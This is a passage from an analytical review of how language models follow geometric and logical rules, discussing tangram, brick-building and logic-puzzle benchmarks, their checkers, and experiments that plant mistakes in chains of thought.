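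Liu and colleagues also tested whether the answer format caused the models' failures. In a simplified format, the model gave only a rotation, an optional reflection and a shift for each piece, and a program calculated the corners, so pieces could not be deformed. GPT-5.2 still solved no puzzles, with physical errors in 99% of its answers, and Gemini's success rate fell from 22% to 4%. They take this as evidence that the models have difficulty deciding where the pieces go, not writing out coordinates.

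That conclusion goes a little too far, because the simplified format also adds a difficulty. In the full format, a model can copy a corner of the outline straight into a piece. In the simplified format, the rotation turns the piece about the origin, and the model has to allow for this when it chooses the shift. For example, if a triangle's right angle starts at (4, 0), a quarter turn anticlockwise moves that corner to (0, 4). To bring it to (1, 1), the model must write a shift of (1, −3), which it can't copy from the outline. This seems to have been a serious problem, since GPT-5.2's likeness score fell from 58% to 7% and Gemini's from 86% to 37%, and forbidding deformation alone shouldn't push the pieces off the outline altogether. A cleaner test would let the model write corners as before and have a program replace each deformed piece with the nearest rigid one.

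### What "valid" means in BrickBench

The tangram models had to work without a checker. In *BrickBench*, Kulits, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested brick building with and without one, and on much larger objects. They used agents, which are models that can write and run programs, inspect the results and revise. The agents received 300 prompts, such as one for a pelican riding a bicycle. A hundred prompts allow at most 400 parts, another hundred require between 400 and 4,000, and the rest limit the agent to the 783 pieces of one retail set.

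The agents normally build with a toolkit that finds parts in a library of more than 14,000 types, joins them by their connectors and draws the result from any angle. Its checker identifies the parts at fault. A build is valid if it keeps to the part limits, has no colliding parts, and stays still under simulated gravity. The simulation treats each connected component as one rigid block, and the build fails if any point moves more than three quarters of a stud's height.

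This definition does not require the parts to be connected. A prompt may describe several objects, such as a dog sitting at a table with a mug in front of it, so Kulits and colleagues allow a build to have any number of separate components as long as none falls. The row of three bricks lying end to end, which was invalid in the earlier test, would pass here. If the limit is 400 parts, a single brick would also pass, and so would 400 loose bricks spread across the floor.

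The agents' scores therefore don't show whether their builds hold together, though Kulits and colleagues report the number of components separately. On the prompts for large sets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.2 components per build, and the cheaper GLM 5.3 Flash averaged 40. The checker also doesn't test how strong a joint is. A heavy arm attached by one stud passes if the whole build balances, even though a real one might sag or drop off.

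To measure whether a build matches its prompt, Kulits and colleagues break the prompt into yes-or-no questions about its objects, their properties and how they relate. A vision model answers the questions from eight pictures of the build. The pictures show only the outside, so parts that overlap inside a wall don't affect the score.

### Taking the tools away

With the toolkit, five of the eleven agents produced a valid build for every prompt, and the other six did so for at least 80% of prompts. Kulits and colleagues then removed the toolkit for two agents, GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Both kept their command line, the parts library and an introduction to the file format, and had to meet the same requirements. Astra's rate of valid builds fell from 100% to 40%, and Luna produced one valid build in 300.

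The tools barely changed how well the builds matched the prompts. Astra satisfied 94.0% of the content questions without the tools and 95.4% with them. Luna did slightly better without them (81.3% against 79.2%), and the builds it made without them also won more side-by-side comparisons. But those builds averaged 156 colliding pairs of parts and 83 components. The tangram failure recurred here on a larger scale, with objects that looked like what the tester asked for but that nobody could build.

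Astra's collisions were unevenly spread across its builds. Without the tools, it averaged about seven colliding pairs per build. If these builds had been as large as the ones it made with the tools, and collisions had occurred at random in proportion to build size, about 12% of the builds would have had no collisions. But at least 40% had none, since that many were valid, so independent slips don't explain the results well. The collisions were evidently concentrated in some builds, much as the errors in *ArgGYM*'s logic puzzles were concentrated in particular puzzles.

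The fall from 100% to 40% does not isolate the effect of removing the checker, because the agents also lost the functions for placing parts, the pictures of their work, and the toolkit's data on connectors. The file format, LDraw, records where each part goes but not how it connects to others, so an unaided agent had to work out from the shapes of the parts where a clip would grip a bar. This is a milder version of the problem in the three-brick test, which did not give the brick length.

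In *BrickWright*, Pun, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar toolkit by removing its parts one by one. Their 512 prompts were captions of brick models designed by people. A build was valid if it used real parts and none of them collided or floated. The researchers also told the agents to make a single connected object.

| Agent | Neither | Building functions only | Checker only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
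| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% | 59% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9% | 53% | 99.6% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

The building functions snap parts to a grid and line up their connectors. They alone raised GPT-6 Luna from 9% to 53%, so a large share of its unaided failures came from having to calculate positions, not from disregarding the rules. The checker helped every agent more than the functions did. With the checker and no building functions, Luna reached 99.6%, partly by attempting less. Its builds averaged seven parts, compared with 27 with the full toolkit, and looked much less like what the captions described.

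The perfect scores in the last column also need some care, because the agents kept revising their work until a checker passed it, and the same checker then scored it. A person experienced with LEGO design reviewed doubtful cases, but only for faults the checker might have reported wrongly, not for faults it might have missed.

The physical faults that BrickWright's checker found during Claude Haiku 5.5's builds most often involved connectivity. For GPT-6 Astra, 90% of physically faulty attempts contained a collision and 30% had a connectivity fault. Astra's pattern is the opposite of what most models showed in the tangram tests, and the method of building may explain why. As with the grid squares, attaching each part to an earlier one keeps the object connected. Avoiding collisions is now the harder task, because the agent must compare each new part with everything else nearby, and the library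 has thousands of irregular shapes.

### Checking, rejecting and restricting

An agent that receives a checker's report can decide how to repair the build. Other systems leave the model less choice by enforcing the rules while it writes.

BrickGPT, the brick-removing system mentioned earlier, uses rejection and rollback. In *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on more than 47,000 stable structures, made from eight types of brick on a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. The trained model still made errors, so they added checks. Each time the model writes a brick, a program tests whether the brick exists in the library, lies inside the grid and doesn't overlap the bricks already there. If the brick fails, the model tries again. Once the structure is complete, the program calculates the forces on every brick. If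 any are unstable, it removes the first unstable brick and every brick added after it, and the model resumes from there.

The program can reject an overlap immediately because no later brick can fix it. It checks stability later because a structure that would fall down halfway through may be stable when finished. Connectivity can also fail partway through and hold at the end. In the valid construction {(0,0), (4,0), (2,1)} from the previous section, the first two bricks are separate until the third joins them. A program that required connectivity after every brick would reject the second one and never complete the construction.

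Rejecting illegal placements wastes work, and it can fail if the model keeps proposing the same kind. *BriConstrain* (Magar, Hertz and colleagues, 2026) instead prevents the model from writing them. The model chooses a new part and an existing part to attach it to. A program then looks up the ways those two types of part can join, discards any that would cause a collision, and sets to zero the probability of any token that leads only to discarded placements.

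For example, suppose the model has placed 4-stud bricks at (0,0) and (2,1) and is about to attach another on top of the one at (0,0). To join it, the new brick's x must be between −3 and 3. To avoid the brick at (2,1), x must be at most −2 or at least 6. Only −3 and −2 meet both conditions. If the minus sign and the digits are separate tokens, the program allows only the minus sign at first, then only 3 or 2. The choice between those two depends on the model's own probabilities. If the upper brick were at (0,1) instead, no value of x would work, and the program would stop the model from choosing the lower brick as an attachment point.

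Magar and colleagues applied the method to BrickNet, a model that learned from human designs and writes each part together with its connection. Without restrictions, BrickNet avoided collisions in 31% of its builds. Restricting placements raised this to 47%, and nearly all the remaining illegal parts were attached to parts with no legal space left. Blocking attachment to those parts as well raised the figure to 91%. Rejection with up to eight attempts per part reached 74% and took 2.1 times as long as unrestricted writing for each token kept, compared with 1.3 times for the restricted version. In a second format, which states positions without naming connectors, unrestricted writing avoided collisions in 15% of builds, rejection in 33% and restriction in 65%.

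Those figures come from the collision test that the program itself used during writing. Magar and colleagues also scored the BrickNet builds with a different test, based on the one in a popular design program. Restriction fell from 91% to 64% and rejection from 74% to 51%. Restriction still scored higher, but a good part of its apparent success was specific to one checker. BrickWright's 100% has not been tested with a second checker in this way.

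Another test made illegal placements less likely instead of impossible, in case the model was right where the lookup table was wrong. When BrickNet overrode the penalty, it put almost all its probability on placements outside the permitted set, and about 70% of these overrides caused collisions. The model was therefore confident in placements that conflicted with the parts already there, rather than unsure and drawing at random. This is what one would expect from a model that has learned how parts usually go together and applies that pattern even where there is no room.

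Legal placement doesn't ensure that a build resembles what was requested, though. Magar and colleagues found that their restricted builds matched the captions no better than unrestricted ones. In the most extreme case, Kulits and colleagues ran BrickGPT on the hundred BrickBench prompts with the 400-part limit, and every build was valid, but BrickGPT satisfied 2% of the content questions. A test that reported only validity would put it level with GPT-6 Astra. The low content score is partly due to a mismatch between the system and the test, since BrickGPT learned only 21 categories of object and has no colours or special parts in its basic form. Still, its failure is the opposite of GPT-5.6 Luna's without the tools, where Luna produced recognisable objects that couldn't be built.

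### Training instead of checking

A developer can also use the checker only during training. In *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to imitate stable structures. They argue that imitation mostly teaches local sequences of bricks, and that small errors build up into collisions and loose pieces. So in a second stage, the model generated its own complete structures and a program scored them. The score drops by 2 points for each cell that more than one brick occupies, down to a limit of −10, and rises with connectivity, interlocking and likeness to the target shape. This training makes high-scoring structures more probable.

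The finished model writes the whole structure in one pass. Xu and colleagues report very low rates of collision and instability, and 94% less waiting time than BrickGPT with its rollbacks. If these rates hold for shapes unlike those in training, the model has learned something imitation alone did not teach it. But it has learned one fixed set of rules. The prompt contains the target shape, and the results don't show what the model would do if the user stated a different rule.

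A covering puzzle provides weak evidence that gains from such training may not extend to harder problems. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an old, small model, on placing polyominoes (shapes made of grid squares) to cover target cells without overlapping or leaving the board. Before training, the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts on between 1% and 5% of boards, depending on their difficulty. After training on 4,000 of the easiest boards, it reached 32% on new boards of that kind and 2.5% on the hardest. Training on a mixture of difficulties gave 10% on the easiest boards and 5% on the hardest. The drop on harder boards is consistent with a skill tied to familiar boards, but the score also depends on how well the pieces cover the targets, and hard boards would be difficult even for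 a model that follows the rules.

Another experiment by Astorga and colleagues tested the effect of checking more directly. They had an even smaller model search for solutions to four non-geometric problems, such as packing a knapsack under a weight limit. When a program discarded illegal steps during the search, 73% of the finished solutions were legal, compared with 16% without the program.

### Whether a checked build counts as rule following

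BrickGPT and BrickNet receive a description of an object but no rules, so they can't be following a stated rule even when their output is legal. The rule is in the program around them. If a developer changed that program to require a one-stud gap between neighbouring bricks, the output would change while the model and the prompt stayed the same. It is reasonable to call the whole system rule-abiding, and that may be enough for someone who wants a buildable toy, but the legal output is not evidence that the model works from rules.

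Feedback is a less clear case, because the checker reports what is wrong and the agent has to work out how to fix it. An agent could also succeed without understanding the report, by trying again until something passed. The BrickWright results allow a rough comparison of these possibilities. GPT-6 Luna passed its first check on 26.8% of prompts. If it had ignored the reports and made a fresh attempt each time with the same chance of success, it would have passed within three checks on about 61% of prompts (1 − 0.732³).

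| Agent | Passed first check | Passed within three checks | Expected from three blind attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55% | 95% | 91% |

All four agents did better than blind repetition, though Luna did only slightly better. The last column probably overstates how well blind repetition would do, because the prompts that agents fail on the first attempt are likely to be harder than average. So the agents seem to have used the reports. The comparison is rough, because the agents edited their earlier work instead of starting again, and some early checks may have been on unfinished builds.

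GPT-6 Astra's behavior without a checker provides better evidence. Pun and colleagues examined the programs it wrote while building unaided for BrickWright's prompts. In 83% of cases, it had written a program that read the finished file and raised an error if some condition failed. A model that only reproduced familiar-looking builds would have no use for such a program. To write one, the model has to turn a condition into a procedure that applies to an arrangement it has not seen before, which is close to what rule following requires.

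Yet only 69% of Astra's unaided builds were valid, so its programs must often have missed something. One possible reason is that the unaided agent had the shapes of the parts but no list of their connectors, which made it hard to test properly whether the parts were connected. Another is that some programs may have tested only simple things, such as the number of parts, since Pun and colleagues identified the checking programs by their form.

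A tester could learn more by adding a condition to the prompt that the supplied checker doesn't cover and scoring it with a separate program that the agent never sees. The checker covers collisions and floating parts, so the added condition could be that no two touching bricks share a colour. BrickWright already invites agents to write their own tests for what a prompt asks, and builds that passed every physical check but failed one of these tests account for 4% to 8% of the failed checks. The agents were therefore holding their builds to some conditions that nobody else enforced. But the agents chose and wrote these tests, so a condition they overlooked would never appear as a failure.

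## Connectivity puzzles and the causes of failed solutions

Brick tests score finished objects, so they can show which rule a build broke but rarely why. Logic puzzles make the cause easier to study, because a program can find each board's solution and reasoning models write thousands of words of working before they answer. Researchers can search that working for mistakes, and they can also plant a mistake in it and count how often the model still reaches a valid answer. Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) did both in *TopoBench*.

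TopoBench has 900 boards, 50 at each of three difficulty levels for each of six puzzle types. The prompt gives the full rules and one solved example, without the solution steps. The model has a single attempt and up to 100,000 tokens, and it can't run code. A checker marks the finished board right or wrong, with no partial credit.

### Bridges on a small board

In Bridges (also called Hashiwokakero), the solver draws bridges between numbered islands. Bridges run horizontally or vertically and can't cross islands or other bridges. At most two bridges can join the same pair of islands. The number on each island must equal the number of bridges that end there, and the bridges must connect all the islands into one group.

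Here is a board with four islands, followed by three attempts at it. A double line stands for two bridges.

```
  board         A           B           C

  2 . 2       2 = 2       2 . 2       2 - 2
  . . .       . . .       " . "       | . |
  2 . 2       2 = 2       2 . 2       2 - 2
```

These are the only arrangements that match the numbers. If the top pair of islands shares *t* bridges, each needs 2 − *t* more, which must run down the sides. That leaves *t* bridges for the bottom pair, and *t* can be 0, 1 or 2. A solver that checked the islands one at a time would accept all three arrangements. But A and B each leave the islands in two separate groups, so only C is valid.

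Maniparambil and colleagues add a rule in their description of the puzzle: the islands must be connected without loops. The prompt doesn't include this rule, and C is a loop. If the checker enforced it, models would lose marks for solutions that followed the prompt. This can't have happened often, because two models solved every easy and medium board when given the boards in another format.

Another of the six puzzles, Pattern, has a stranger discrepancy. Pattern is an ordinary nonogram, in which numbers beside each row and column give the lengths of the runs of filled cells. The prompt adds that all filled cells must be connected horizontally or vertically. Its own solved example breaks this rule:

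```
  . . # # #
  . . # # #
  . . # . #
  # . # . #
  # # . . .
```

The three filled cells at the bottom left touch none of the others. The sentence probably means only that each run must be unbroken. GPT-5 Mini solved 92% of the easy Pattern boards, so unless most of those boards have connected solutions, it didn't take the sentence literally. It may have inferred the intended meaning from the example, or it may have applied the nonogram rules it already knew. The second would be a failure on a test designed to detect reliance on familiar rules, but here it is scored as correct.

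### Scores by puzzle and difficulty

GPT-5 Mini was the strongest of the nine models tested.

| Puzzle | Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridges | Link numbered islands into one group | 90% | 72% | 44% |
| Pattern | Fill cells to match run lengths | 92% | 90% | 44% |
| Undead | Place monsters to match what is visible through mirrors | 88% | 80% | 52% |
| Flow Free | Join matching letters by paths that fill the board | 66% | 22% | 2% |
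| Galaxies | Divide the board into regions with half-turn symmetry | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Loopy | Draw one closed loop that matches the clues | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 71% | 44% | 24% |

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 60%, 35% and 9%, and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 58%, 37% and 10%. Beyond the easy level, the nine models together solved only one Loopy board and no Galaxies boards.

Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that a constraint on the whole board, such as loop closure or symmetry, is harder than one that a solver can break into smaller checks. But Bridges requires connectivity across the whole board, and it was one of the easier puzzles. The length of the answer may also matter. The answer to a 10 × 10 Bridges board is 100 characters long. For a 10 × 10 Loopy board, the model must mark each of 220 possible edges as drawn or not drawn and put the marks in the right rows and columns.

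Scores fall more steeply from medium to hard than independent errors would explain. Pattern, a nonogram puzzle, is the best puzzle for checking this because its levels differ only in board size, whereas the other puzzles also require longer deductions at higher levels. GPT-5 Mini solved 90% of the medium boards, which have 49 cells. With a fixed chance of error on each cell, it should have solved about 81% of the hard boards, which have 100 cells (0.9 raised to the power 100/49), but it solved 44%. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 also scored well below the rates this calculation predicts for them. The drop looks more like difficulty with unfamiliar board sizes than an accumulation of errors, though a larger nonogram may also need more steps of deduction per cell, which would lower the expected score.

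### Labelling mistakes in 750 chains of thought

To find out why solutions failed, Maniparambil and colleagues collected 750 chains of thought from DeepSeek V3.2, the strongest of their models that reveals its reasoning in full. They excluded Loopy. GPT-5 Mini read each chain alongside the correct solution and assigned it up to three of eleven labels. Of the chains, 455 ended in a wrong answer.

| Label | Meaning | Share of failed chains |
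| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit surrender | Gives up or asks for a solver | 76% |
| Repeated reasoning | Retries the same moves from the same position | 33% |
| Representation drift | Changes how it reads the symbols or coordinates | 33% |
| Premature commitment | Follows a wrong path for three or more steps | 32% |
| State-tracking failure | Describes a board that doesn't match its own moves | 18% |
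| Incomplete output | Gives no complete final answer | 12% |
| Constraint forgetting | Makes a move that breaks a rule | 4% |

The top row bears on whether models follow rules or match patterns. In the tangram tests, models usually submitted illegal arrangements. DeepSeek more often reported that it had no solution, which a system that only produced what usually looks right would be unlikely to do. It hadn't run out of tokens either, since the reasoning chains that ended this way averaged about 42,000, less than half the limit.

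The figures in the lower rows are harder to trust. Each chain could receive at most three labels, so any further faults went unrecorded, and surrender took one of the three in most failures. The labeller could also see which moves were wrong. It could therefore apply the label for premature commitment when a methodical solver tried a plausible move, followed it for four steps and found a contradiction, even though this is a reasonable way to search. The figure for constraint forgetting is kept low by a definition that excludes illegal moves the model considers and then rejects.

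### Planting mistakes in a correct start

Labeling a mistake in a failed attempt doesn't show that the mistake caused the failure. To test for causes, Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek about the first 15% of a correct solution, written out as moves and boards, and asked it to continue. In other runs they altered this opening. They used 300 Bridges boards and 300 Undead boards for each condition.

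The intervention for premature commitment replaced the whole opening with a path that went wrong at the first move but hadn't yet broken any obvious rule. The one for constraint forgetting added a violation at the last step, such as giving an island too many bridges. The one for state-tracking failure changed one bridge cell in each of the last three boards but left the list of moves correct. The one for repeated reasoning inserted two detours down a wrong path, each followed by a return to the starting point. Two control conditions added the same amount of text without those detours.

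| Altered opening | Bridges solved | Change | Undead solved | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.2% | | 44.7% | |
| Premature commitment | 45.4% | −20.8 | 33.3% | −11.3 |
| Constraint forgetting | 55.6% | −10.6 | 33.3% | −11.3 |
| State-tracking failure | 58.4% | −7.8 | 33.0% | −11.7 |
| Repeated reasoning | 62.2% | −4.0 | 39.0% | −5.7 |
| Control: repeats of correct moves | 67.3% | +1.1 | 44.3% | −0.3 |
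| Control: random material | 65.7% | −0.5 | 35.7% | −9.0 |

The losses from premature commitment and constraint forgetting are too large to be chance on both puzzles. The loss from state-tracking failure is clear on Undead and borderline on Bridges. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that repeated reasoning has no effect and is a harmless by-product of searching.

That reading is a bit too strong. Both estimates are negative, and with 300 boards per condition the margin of error is around 8 points, so a real loss of 10 points would be compatible with either. On Undead, random material alone lowered the score by 9 points, more than the repetition did. The experiment also doesn't test the most obvious way repetition could hurt, which is by using up the model's tokens. Two short excursions use little of a 100,000-token allowance, whereas a model working without intervention might repeat the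 same loop for a long time.

### Why common mistakes can do little harm

Constraint forgetting was the rarest of the main labels, but deliberately introducing this mistake substantially lowered the chance of success. Repeated reasoning was eight times as common but had a much smaller effect when introduced. These results are compatible because the labels measure how often a mistake appears in failed attempts, while the experiment measures how much one such mistake lowers the chance of success.

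A common mistake can be harmless if the puzzle's difficulty causes both the mistake and the failure. On a hard board, a model searches for longer and so repeats itself more, and it also fails more often. In that case the repetition does not contribute to the failure, and removing it would change little.

Constraint forgetting can do a lot of damage when it happens because the move list and the drawn board still agree. If an island marked 2 receives a third bridge, both show the bridge, and the model can find the error only by counting the bridges and comparing the total with the rule. When the board and the move list disagree, the model can find the fault by comparing them. Maniparambil and colleagues use this difference to explain why state-tracking failure did less harm. The explanation is sensible, but the data barely support the ranking. The two conditions differ by under 3 points on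 Bridges, and state-tracking failure did slightly more damage on Undead.

Identifying what causes most failures requires both numbers. The labeller found constraint forgetting in 4% of the 455 failed chains, or about 18. Even if it was the only error in all of them, eliminating it would solve about 18 more of the 750 boards, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. The same calculation for premature commitment gives about 146 boards, or 19 points. Maniparambil and colleagues' conclusion that these "two failure modes dominate" is therefore plausible for premature commitment, subject to the hindsight problem, but holds for constraint forgetting only if the labeller missed most cases.

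The planted mistakes also test rule following more directly, since a model that builds its solution by following the rules should adapt to an error in its history. DeepSeek solved 55.6% of the Bridges boards with a planted violation, 84% of its normal rate. Because an answer that kept the illegal bridge would fail the checker, the model must usually have noticed the bridge or ignored the opening and started afresh. Maniparambil and colleagues write that the model largely lacks the ability to check moves against the rules, but their results suggest that it has this ability and sometimes fails.

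Recovery from a planted wrong first move depended heavily on board size. DeepSeek solved 94% of easy Bridges boards with or without the planted move, but the move cut its score from 82% to 43% on medium boards and from 32% to 8% on hard ones. On a small board, a wrong first move leads to a contradiction almost at once, but on a large board the contradiction may be many moves away, and the model has to reconsider the first move before there is any proof that it is wrong.

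Some of the planted violations changed the puzzle's clues instead of introducing an illegal move. One Bridges variant altered the number on an island, and two Undead variants altered the clues. A model that used an altered clue would be solving a different puzzle, perhaps without error. The published figures pool the variants, so they don't show how much of the loss came from models solving the altered puzzle.

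### Writing the same board in a different format

A model can apply every rule correctly and still fail if it misreads the board. TopoBench's standard format draws each board in plain characters, and a model's tokens don't line up with the cells. One row of five cells might become four tokens, while a row of five dots might become one, so the model has to work out which cell lies above which from rows with different numbers of tokens.

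Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote the same boards as integers separated by commas, which gives each row a more regular sequence of tokens. They also tried writing the integers as nested JSON lists. The table shows how the JSON version changed the percentage solved, averaged over the three difficulty levels.

| Puzzle | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridges | +15.3 | +38.7 | +14.0 |
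| Galaxies | +17.3 | +29.3 | +23.3 |
| Loopy | +13.3 | +12.0 | +3.3 |
| Flow Free | +4.7 | +10.0 | +3.3 |
| Pattern | −12.7 | +4.7 | −8.0 |
| Undead | −7.3 | −25.3 | −36.7 |

Some scores rose sharply with a change of format. Gemini 3 Flash went from 22% to 90% on hard Bridges boards and from 16% to 98% on easy Galaxies boards. The rules and puzzles stayed the same, so its original scores are little evidence of whether it can keep track of connectivity or symmetry. Scores on hard Galaxies and hard Loopy boards remained at zero in every format, which may reflect a real difficulty with those constraints at that size.

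Scores fell instead on Undead, and on Pattern for two of the three models, when the boards were written as plain comma-separated integers. GPT-5 Mini's score on hard Pattern boards dropped from 44% to zero. Regular tokens are evidently not the only factor. In Undead, a slash looks like the mirror it represents, and if a number replaces it, the model has to remember what the number stands for. That may explain the drop on Undead, but it wouldn't explain the one on Pattern.

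Adding a picture to the character version did little to improve scores. Gemini gained 7 points on Bridges and GPT-5 Mini lost 18 on Pattern, but most other changes were small.

### Leaving the bookkeeping to a program

In another experiment, Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek a program that kept track of the current board and answered queries about it. The program rejected illegal moves, as the checkers did in the brick-building systems, but never suggested a move. They tested DeepSeek on 50 hard Bridges boards, adding the tools one at a time.

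| Tools available | Solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40% |
| Making moves, drawing the current board | 26% |
| The same, plus how many bridges each island still needs | 42% |
| The same, plus a list of legal moves | 44% |
| The same, plus the connected components | 48% |
| The same, plus links that could join two components | 50% |
| Making moves and bridge counts, without the drawing | 46% |
| All tools except the drawing | 50% |

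DeepSeek did worse with only moves and a drawing than with no tools. It asked for the drawing about 12 times per board and repeatedly placed a bridge and then removed it. Adding the counts raised its score again. The drawing and the counts describe the same position, but to get a count from the drawing, the model has to look in four directions from an island and interpret the bridge symbols. From these results and the format test, Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is extracting constraints from the grid rather than reasoning about them.

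The improvement from 40% to 50% amounts to five boards out of 50. The margin of error on a difference between two such scores is about 19 points, so the gain could easily be luck. The gap between 26% and 50% is large enough to take seriously, and it supports the narrower claim that exact numbers help this model more than another drawing does. On medium boards, the full set of tools raised the score from 80% to 92%, which is consistent with this.

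The 40% baseline may also be a little high by chance. The same researchers tested nine changes to the prompt on hard Bridges boards, such as advice to plan, advice to backtrack and worked examples of recovering from a mistake. Eight of the nine scored below the baseline, and the average was 31%. An instruction to check every island's count at the end scored lowest, at 24%. Extra instructions may interfere with a reasoning model's own method, but a baseline that was too high would also make all nine changes look worse. On a separate set of 100 hard boards, with part of the solution supplied, DeepSeek solved 32%. If its true rate is nearer to that, the advice did almost no harm and the tools helped more than they seemed to.

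### How much the bottleneck claim explains

The format test is the stronger half of the argument because it removes a suspected cause and the score recovers, but it also shows that the claim is too broad. DeepSeek went from 40% to 74% on hard Bridges boards with comma-separated integers and no tools. The model still had to use a grid to find each island's neighbours, spot blocked routes and add up bridges. Since it did this much better once the cells were easy to tell apart, much of its trouble seems to have been with reading the characters, which comes before extracting constraints.

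The tools list every island with its number, so they should have removed that step as well, but they helped far less than the integers did. One reason may be that using tools over many turns itself hurts performance, as the 26% score suggests. Another is that something besides extraction must be stopping the model on half the hard boards, which stayed unsolved even after a program took over counting, checking legality and tracing connected components. A search that commits too early would be consistent with this. With the list of components, which does the whole-board connectivity check for the model, it solved two more boards out of 50. Connectivity therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason DeepSeek failed on Bridges, though there may be deeper reasons why it is hard for these networks, which a later section discusses.

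The experiments with planted mistakes and tools used only one model, with two puzzles for the planted mistakes and one for the tools. The format change that improved scores on Bridges lowered scores on Undead by up to 37 points, so conclusions from Bridges may not apply even to the rest of TopoBench.

*MindTopo* (2026), a collection of visual puzzles about knots, mazes, pipes and similar objects, gives some independent evidence that misreading is a cause of failure. Of the failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5 on its reasoning tasks, 47.5% came from perception, 33.8% from not following instructions, and under 2% from explicit mistakes about topology. The method favours perception because it attributes each failure to its earliest cause, as did the method behind the earlier figure of 80% for picture puzzles.

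Two other findings from *MindTopo* fit the pattern-matching explanation better. In one task, any tile may swap places with the blank, but both models played it as the familiar sliding puzzle, in which only neighbouring tiles move. This sort of misunderstanding accounted for 67% of the failures on that task. Further training sharply improved performance on tasks with recurring visual patterns, such as recognising knots, but barely improved it on connectivity across a whole maze.

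### Whether chains of thought reveal causes

People who label a chain of thought assume that the written reasoning resembles the computation that produced the answer, but it might not. A model could reach a conclusion another way and write a plausible derivation, or make an error that never appears in the text. Maniparambil and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier research on unfaithful explanations.

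Planting mistakes avoids part of the problem. Changing the text changed the success rate, so the model does use what is written, whatever else goes on inside it. The experiment shows that a wrong opening would do harm, but because the researchers wrote the mistakes, it doesn't show that the model's own failures began that way. One could test that by correcting the first error in a failed chain and letting the model continue from there.

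*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., June 2026) uses a stricter method to check a model's reasoning. A language model breaks the reasoning into single claims, such as "there is already a 4 in column 5", and a puzzle program checks each claim that can be verified. Another model then links each claim to the earlier claims it depends on. Whether a claim is true no longer depends on a labeller's judgment, but the links still do. The researchers inspected 200 links by hand and found 75.5% fully correct.

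They use the resulting graph to measure how focused the reasoning is. Imagine putting equal weights on the claims that depend on nothing else and letting the weight flow along the links, splitting equally wherever a claim leads to several others. Some claims carry a lot of the flow and others very little. The entropy *H* measures how evenly it spreads. If *V* is the number of claims in the chain and *C* is the smallest number that states the solution, then

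efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log C).

Suppose a chain contains 64 claims about a puzzle that takes 4 claims to solve. The efficiency is 0 if the flow spreads evenly over all 64 claims, because *H* is then log 64, and 1 if it spreads evenly over only 4. If it spreads evenly over 16, the efficiency is (log 64 − log 16) / (log 64 − log 4), which is 0.5.

On solved puzzles, this measure was unrelated to the length of the chain (a correlation of −0.05) and moderately related to the share of claims that were true (about 0.33). Longer chains mostly contained more checking around the solution. On the Tents puzzle, failed chains had less than half the efficiency of successful ones, and their first false claim came earlier. This is consistent with early mistakes misleading a model, as the planted openings did. But these are correlations, and a hard board could cause the early errors, scattered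 reasoning and failure. The measure describes failed reasoning more precisely than labels do, but reveals little more about its cause.

Berdoz and colleagues also scored models on 21 puzzles from the collection that most of TopoBench comes from, using five boards per puzzle at each of four levels.

| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% |
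| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0% |

GPT-5 solved 61 of the 105 boards at the third level and 6 of 105 at the fourth. On the hardest boards, Kimi K2 wrote over 61,000 tokens on average, three times as many as GPT-5, and solved one. The sudden drop resembles TopoBench's, but boards at the top level differ in more than size, so the drop could have come from unfamiliar cases or just from much harder searches.

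### Scores of newer models

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models, including several newer than TopoBench's, on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds. People designed the puzzles and shared them online, usually without solutions. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 solved 27.0% in a single attempt, but with reasoning switched off it solved only one puzzle (0.33%). Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27.3% with extended thinking and 0.3% without. Both models therefore depended on room for intermediate text for almost all of their ability to solve these puzzles. These results date from March 2026, and newer models may do much better.

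Waugh also let models make moves one at a time and ask a checker which rule they had broken and where. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 tried both ways, its score rose from 20.2% to 56.0%, a bigger gain than DeepSeek made with its Bridges tools. But Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking rose only from 28.6% to 33.3%.

Scores on Loopy, listed here as Slitherlink, were no longer near zero. The best model solved 5 of 15, although a third of the puzzles of each kind were short and the ones it solved may have been among those. The best score was also 5 of 15 on Nurikabe, in which all the shaded cells must form one connected region, and on Sudoku, whose rule a solver can check by comparing two cells at a time. Hitori also requires a connected region, and the best model solved 10 of 15. There were too few puzzles of each kind to rank their difficulty precisely, but these scores don't suggest that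 whole-board constraints are what make a puzzle hard for these models.

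## Stating a rule, judging by it and obeying it

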